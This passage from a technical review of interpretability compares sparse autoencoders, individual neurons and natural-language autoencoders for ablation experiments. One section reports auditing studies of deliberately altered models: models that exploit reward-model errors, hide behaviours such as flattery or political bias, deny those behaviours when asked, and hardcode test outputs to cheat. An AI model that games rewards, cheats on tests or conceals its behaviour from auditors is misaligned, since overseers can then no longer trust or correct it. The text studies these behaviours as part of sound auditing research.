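| GPT-2 | 0.0966 | 0.0141 | 5.5% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1101 | 0.0100 | 6% | 99.5% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.0536 | 0.0059 | 6% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0165 | 0.0064 | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.0159 | 0.0110 | 87% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0180 | 0.0177 | 92% | 94.5% |

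The bypass can reverse a comparison between models. With ordinary SAEs, GPT-2 seems to depend on its top features about five times as much as Gemma 2 9B does, but with the bypass it depends on them slightly less than Gemma does.

In the example, a training penalty on feature strengths favours the single aligned feature, which needs a strength of only 12, over the pair of features, which needs a total of 20. ReLU SAEs trained with this penalty shared 95% to 100% of their top 50 features across seeds in all eight models tested. Anthropic used the same kind of penalty for Claude 3 Sonnet, so its SAEs may have been less prone to this problem than the TopK and JumpReLU SAEs that outsiders download.

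The SAEs in the table were small ones trained for the study. For released suites, the paper measured only reconstruction, comparing the share of variance left unexplained outside the main direction with the share left unexplained overall. The two were nearly equal for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The unexplained share outside the main direction was typically twice the overall figure for Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 times for Qwen-Scope. Excluding the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths almost eliminated the gap for Qwen-Scope, whose developers had also filtered out such activations during training.

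Skipping the first token is enough for some models but not others. It reduced the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen2.5 7B.

### Can a benchmark identify the better SAE?

When two SAEs disagree, a researcher might trust the one with the higher benchmark score. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested this idea on SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE benchmarks. Two of its measures use ablation, and both did badly:

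- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a probe trained on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are men. It removes the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** removes the features that matter most to a probe for one category, such as a profession. It compares the damage to that probe with the damage to probes for other categories.

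Chanin ran the benchmarks five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the benchmark's random seed. With 50 features removed, the average targeted probe perturbation score was 0.094, and two SAEs' scores would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart. With 500 features removed, scores on both measures fell as SAEs received more training.

Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Eleven of them scored higher on spurious correlation removal than an ideal SAE with exactly those features, even at the standard setting of ten removed features.

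The most reliable measure uses probes trained on 113 classification datasets, each limited to a few SAE features. With five features per probe, a difference of 0.008 was enough to separate two SAEs. But the measure had trouble distinguishing variants of the same design. It also tests how well features detect concepts, which is a poor guide to the effect of removing them. A benchmark may help identify a badly trained SAE, but it can't show which of two reasonable SAEs gives the right ablation result.

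### What the checks cost

Several checks can help separate a fact about the model from a fact about the dictionary:

| Check | Result that points to the dictionary | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude features aligned with the main direction of variance | The large effects disappear | A sample of activations and one comparison per feature |
| Compare what matching features from two SAEs add at the edited layer | They add different vectors | A second SAE, and running the model only up to that layer |
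| Repeat the whole ablation with a second SAE | The behaviour changes with only one SAE | A second SAE and full runs of the model, including controls |
| Remove related features together | One feature has little effect but the group has a large one | Labelled examples and more ablations |
| Train new SAEs from several seeds | The effect appears with only some seeds | Training several SAEs for each layer |

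The check for massive activations takes little enough compute to do every time. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* estimated the main direction from 50,000 activations and excluded features whose squared cosine with it was at least 0.01. This required no retraining and removed less than 4% of the active dictionary. Of the new top 50 features, 77.5% to 96% recurred across seeds.

Comparing features at the edited layer is a good way to decide which ablations to repeat in full. In the study of image encoders, this comparison wrongly predicted the result for only 23 to 34 of 2,560 pairs in each setting. It can't replace the full test, because later layers may respond differently to similar edits. One pair had an error of 0.178 at the edited layer but 0.451 at the output, and it failed again on new images.

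The second SAE should ideally come from a different training recipe, since two SAEs from one suite may have the same faults. Such an SAE is easy to find for Gemma 2 2B, which has both Gemma Scope and community SAEs, but a researcher who uses a less popular model may have to train one. The SAEs in the massive-activations study each needed only 5 million training tokens, but they had just four times as many features as the activation has entries, so they probably lack features for rare concepts.

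An experimenter can find features that belong together by collecting examples where the concept is present but its main feature is inactive, and testing which other features affect the answer there. If the two SAEs still disagree after the experimenter removes these groups, the experimenter can project out a probe's direction, as in the last step of the earlier selection procedure. This can help decide between the SAEs because it doesn't depend on either dictionary.

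## Is a sparse autoencoder needed at all?

Many ablation experiments don't need an SAE. The introspection, emotion and J-space experiments on Claude all used other kinds of direction, and in late 2026 several researchers argued for returning to single neurons. SAEs have also done poorly in tests of whether they help an auditor discover a model's hidden behaviour. Their main advantage for ablation is that one feature can capture content that many neurons and attention heads add to the residual stream.

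### Why researchers set neurons aside

A neuron in an MLP contributes to the residual stream in much the same way as an SAE feature. It has an activation a and a fixed output vector w, and it adds aw to the stream. Removing it gives

h − aw

Ablating MLP neurons directly doesn't require training a dictionary. It also introduces no reconstruction error, because the neurons' contributions (plus a constant in some models) add up to the MLP's output.

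Researchers moved to SAEs because neurons seemed to mix unrelated things. The most famous example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), recalls two discouraging results from 2023. In a small language model that Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

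Shone and Dunlap (2026) list two more objections in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*: representations appeared to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. If all three objections were right, ablating one neuron would disturb several unrelated abilities and barely affect the one under study.

### One job per neuron?

Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argues that researchers misread this evidence. The cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape, which appears in both a cat's face and a car seen at an angle. It also fires on the corner of a pool table, and round shapes inhibit it, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

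Neurons in recent language models can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, so Goodfire assessed these two "poles" of each neuron separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, it judged that about 90% of poles had one main function and 7% had two related functions. It did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

Even a neuron with one job may not allow a precise edit, because that job can be broad. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Ablating this neuron would affect all three.

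Neel Nanda objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* points out that the increase from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. A closer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model in the OpenAI project. Cammarata re-examined 500 of its neurons at random and judged that about 70% had one main meaning, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports. The model is the same in this comparison, but the tools and the standard differ.

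In the same article, Nanda worries that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something harmful only when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Ablating it on ordinary prompts would then miss its most important effect, a problem that SAE features share.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from ablation. On each forward pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%.

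They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied. A judge model using these descriptions was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages where a neuron fired, but even a vague description can pass this test. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron, then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair, so the descriptions captured much of what the model used.

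Studies disagree about whether it takes more neurons than SAE features to explain a model's behavior. Marks and colleagues needed far more neurons than features to explain subject-verb agreement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) finds that MLP neurons are as sparse as SAE features and uses them to trace circuits. *do we need sparsity afterall*, a 20-hour exploratory project on Gemma-2-2B, tentatively concludes that a sparse dictionary is helpful but not strictly necessary for limited kinds of causal analysis.

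### Neurons against trained methods

In November 2026, Shone, from Anthropic's Fellows programme, and Dunlap, of Anthropic, published tests of neurons on open-weight models. They interpreted neurons by their output as well as by what activates them, using the J-lens to read each neuron's output vector. One neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both on a prompt about who wrote one of the Gospels and on one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's automatic description, which is based on when it fires, doesn't mention "John", so someone searching the descriptions for "John" neurons to ablate would miss it.

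In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the model. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so the fact was spread out but still readable. A null result from ablating one neuron is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

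In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with methods that need training. They chose the neurons with a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, without labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. SAE features did worse than this in AxBench, although on different tasks.

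Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. This comparison is simple because the two models have the same neurons, whereas a dictionary trained on the original may lack a feature for something fine-tuning added.

Shone and Dunlap used the same approach to study "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Ablation results are ambiguous in a similar way, since a wrong answer doesn't show that the information is gone.

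### Sentences in place of features

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same aim as an SAE, which is to reconstruct an activation from something easier to understand, but it uses a paragraph of text where an SAE uses a list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who introduced the method in May 2026, start with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only z and produces an approximation ĥ. Training rewards the verbalizer by

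reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

An untrained copy writes nonsense when given an activation, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries of ordinary text. On Claude models, the finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

The reward doesn't require the description to be true. One description of the carrot prompt quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Broad themes and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than details.

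To change an activation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit the description, reconstruct both versions and steer with the difference:

Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

h_new = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

α sets the size of the edit relative to the activation. Researchers edited the description of the newline in Claude Opus 4.6's rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", among other words. The intervention succeeded about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

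This edit may only have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said even numbers earned a reward, and Claude nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token made odd answers more common than a random vector did. The edit contained no request for an odd number, so Claude probably used the information about the reward. However, a random vector is a weak control, as the bookshelf experiment on GLM-5 showed.

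Anthropic released NLAs for several open models, and Neuronpedia hosts a demo. A comment under instagraham's forum post *Natural Language Autoencoders* lists the models as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. Outsiders could therefore repeat both experiments without training anything. But running an NLA takes much more compute than running an SAE, because an NLA generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, while an SAE needs little more than a matrix multiplication.

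### Do SAEs help an auditor?

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic had trained this model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. It developed dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and an AI auditor had to find the motive behind them. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without one.

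SAEs did not help, with or without the training data. They had features for individual habits but not for the idea of exploiting a reward model. Both tools were trained on generic text, but the NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the altered model and kept what that model had learned. In earlier work, auditors had succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the altered model. The failure therefore seems to come from gaps in the SAE's dictionary, which could also affect anyone who downloads an SAE trained on generic text to study a model with unusual training.

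Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a broader test on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, and had also learned not to confess it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right:

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
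|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Many raw-text prompts written by a second model | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many openings that the model's reply must continue | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Goodfire's SAE provided little benefit on any type of model, though it made a clear difference for one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. Features about regulation and AI governance led the agent to ask about these subjects, and its successes rose from 1 to 8 out of 16. With each of three other tools, the agent succeeded 14 or 15 times.

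The agent also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE showed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

The way the SAE tool chose features may have contributed to its poor result. It listed the 50 strongest features at each token on generic prompts, and the Kobe Bryant example on Claude showed that the strongest features are often not the ones that matter for the answer. More importantly, the agent used the SAE only to read activations and never ablated a feature. AuditBench is therefore evidence that SAEs are a weak source of ideas about an unknown behaviour, but not that they are a poor way to test an idea the researcher already has.

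### What the laboratories decided

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues explained the team's wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI and where progress can be measured. The team still went on to release Gemma Scope 2, which is larger than its first suite. Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy co-wrote both documents. The two decisions are compatible, because a team can stop treating better SAEs as its main goal and still think other researchers will find them useful.

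Anthropic announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety within 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour not mentioned in a model's output and finding its causes. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey's reasons for this change of goal are not a judgment of SAEs. Six months earlier, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) had described SAEs as a valuable tool while presenting a new variant.

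Goodfire retired its SAE demo and API in February 2026, according to a note on *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

### Would two groups remove the same thing?

For someone repeating an ablation, the alternatives differ in what the edit removes and how easily another group can make the same edit:

| Unit | What the edit removes | What someone must train | Do two groups remove the same thing? |
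|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | Its strength times its decoder direction | A dictionary for each layer | Yes with the same SAE and feature number, often not with different SAEs |
| Neuron | Its activation times its output vector | Nothing | Yes, if they pick the same neuron |
| J-lens direction | Everything along one token's direction | Nothing, but they must average gradients over some text | Nearly, if they use the same token and layers |
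| Contrast vector or probe | Everything along the direction | A probe, or nothing for a contrast vector | Only if they share the prompts or the vector |
| NLA description | Whatever the reconstructor associates with the deleted words | Two copies of the model | Only if they share the NLA and the exact text |

Neurons are the most reproducible choice within one model, because they come with its parameters and don't depend on a random seed. But they don't carry over to another model, so repeating a Claude experiment on Llama would still require finding comparable neurons. Neuron labels are becoming easier to get, with Neuronpedia adding 8.6 million neurons from nine models in November 2026.

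Setting a neuron to zero can insert the opposite signal, as the dose calculation showed. The Qwen3.6 result suggests that zeroing a neuron does little harm when its activation is weak, but experimenters usually want to remove strong activations.

The best argument for keeping SAEs is that a single feature can capture what several components add to the residual stream. Suppose three neurons in different layers each add (1, 0), and an attention head adds another (1, 0). A later SAE feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 4 captures the total, so subtracting it removes the concept. Ablating one neuron leaves a strength of 3, and ablating all three still leaves the attention head's contribution. A probe could also be used to remove this direction, but someone would first have to think of the concept and collect examples, whereas an SAE can provide a feature for a concept nobody had thought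 to look for.

Qwen3-32B would be a good model for testing this argument, because Goodfire's neuron audit used it and Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-32B* page offers an SAE with about 65,000 features for its layer 32. An experimenter could ablate one of those features, separately ablate the earlier neurons that contribute most to it, and compare the effects on the same prompts.

Even with a shared SAE, two research teams have to agree on which feature to remove. An experiment published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread used ten sets of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each set, only one feature had a steering effect on the given prompt when the researchers multiplied its strength by a negative number. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, three features seemed related to blue. Two teams that each searched for "blue" and took the first result could remove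 different features and reach opposite conclusions.
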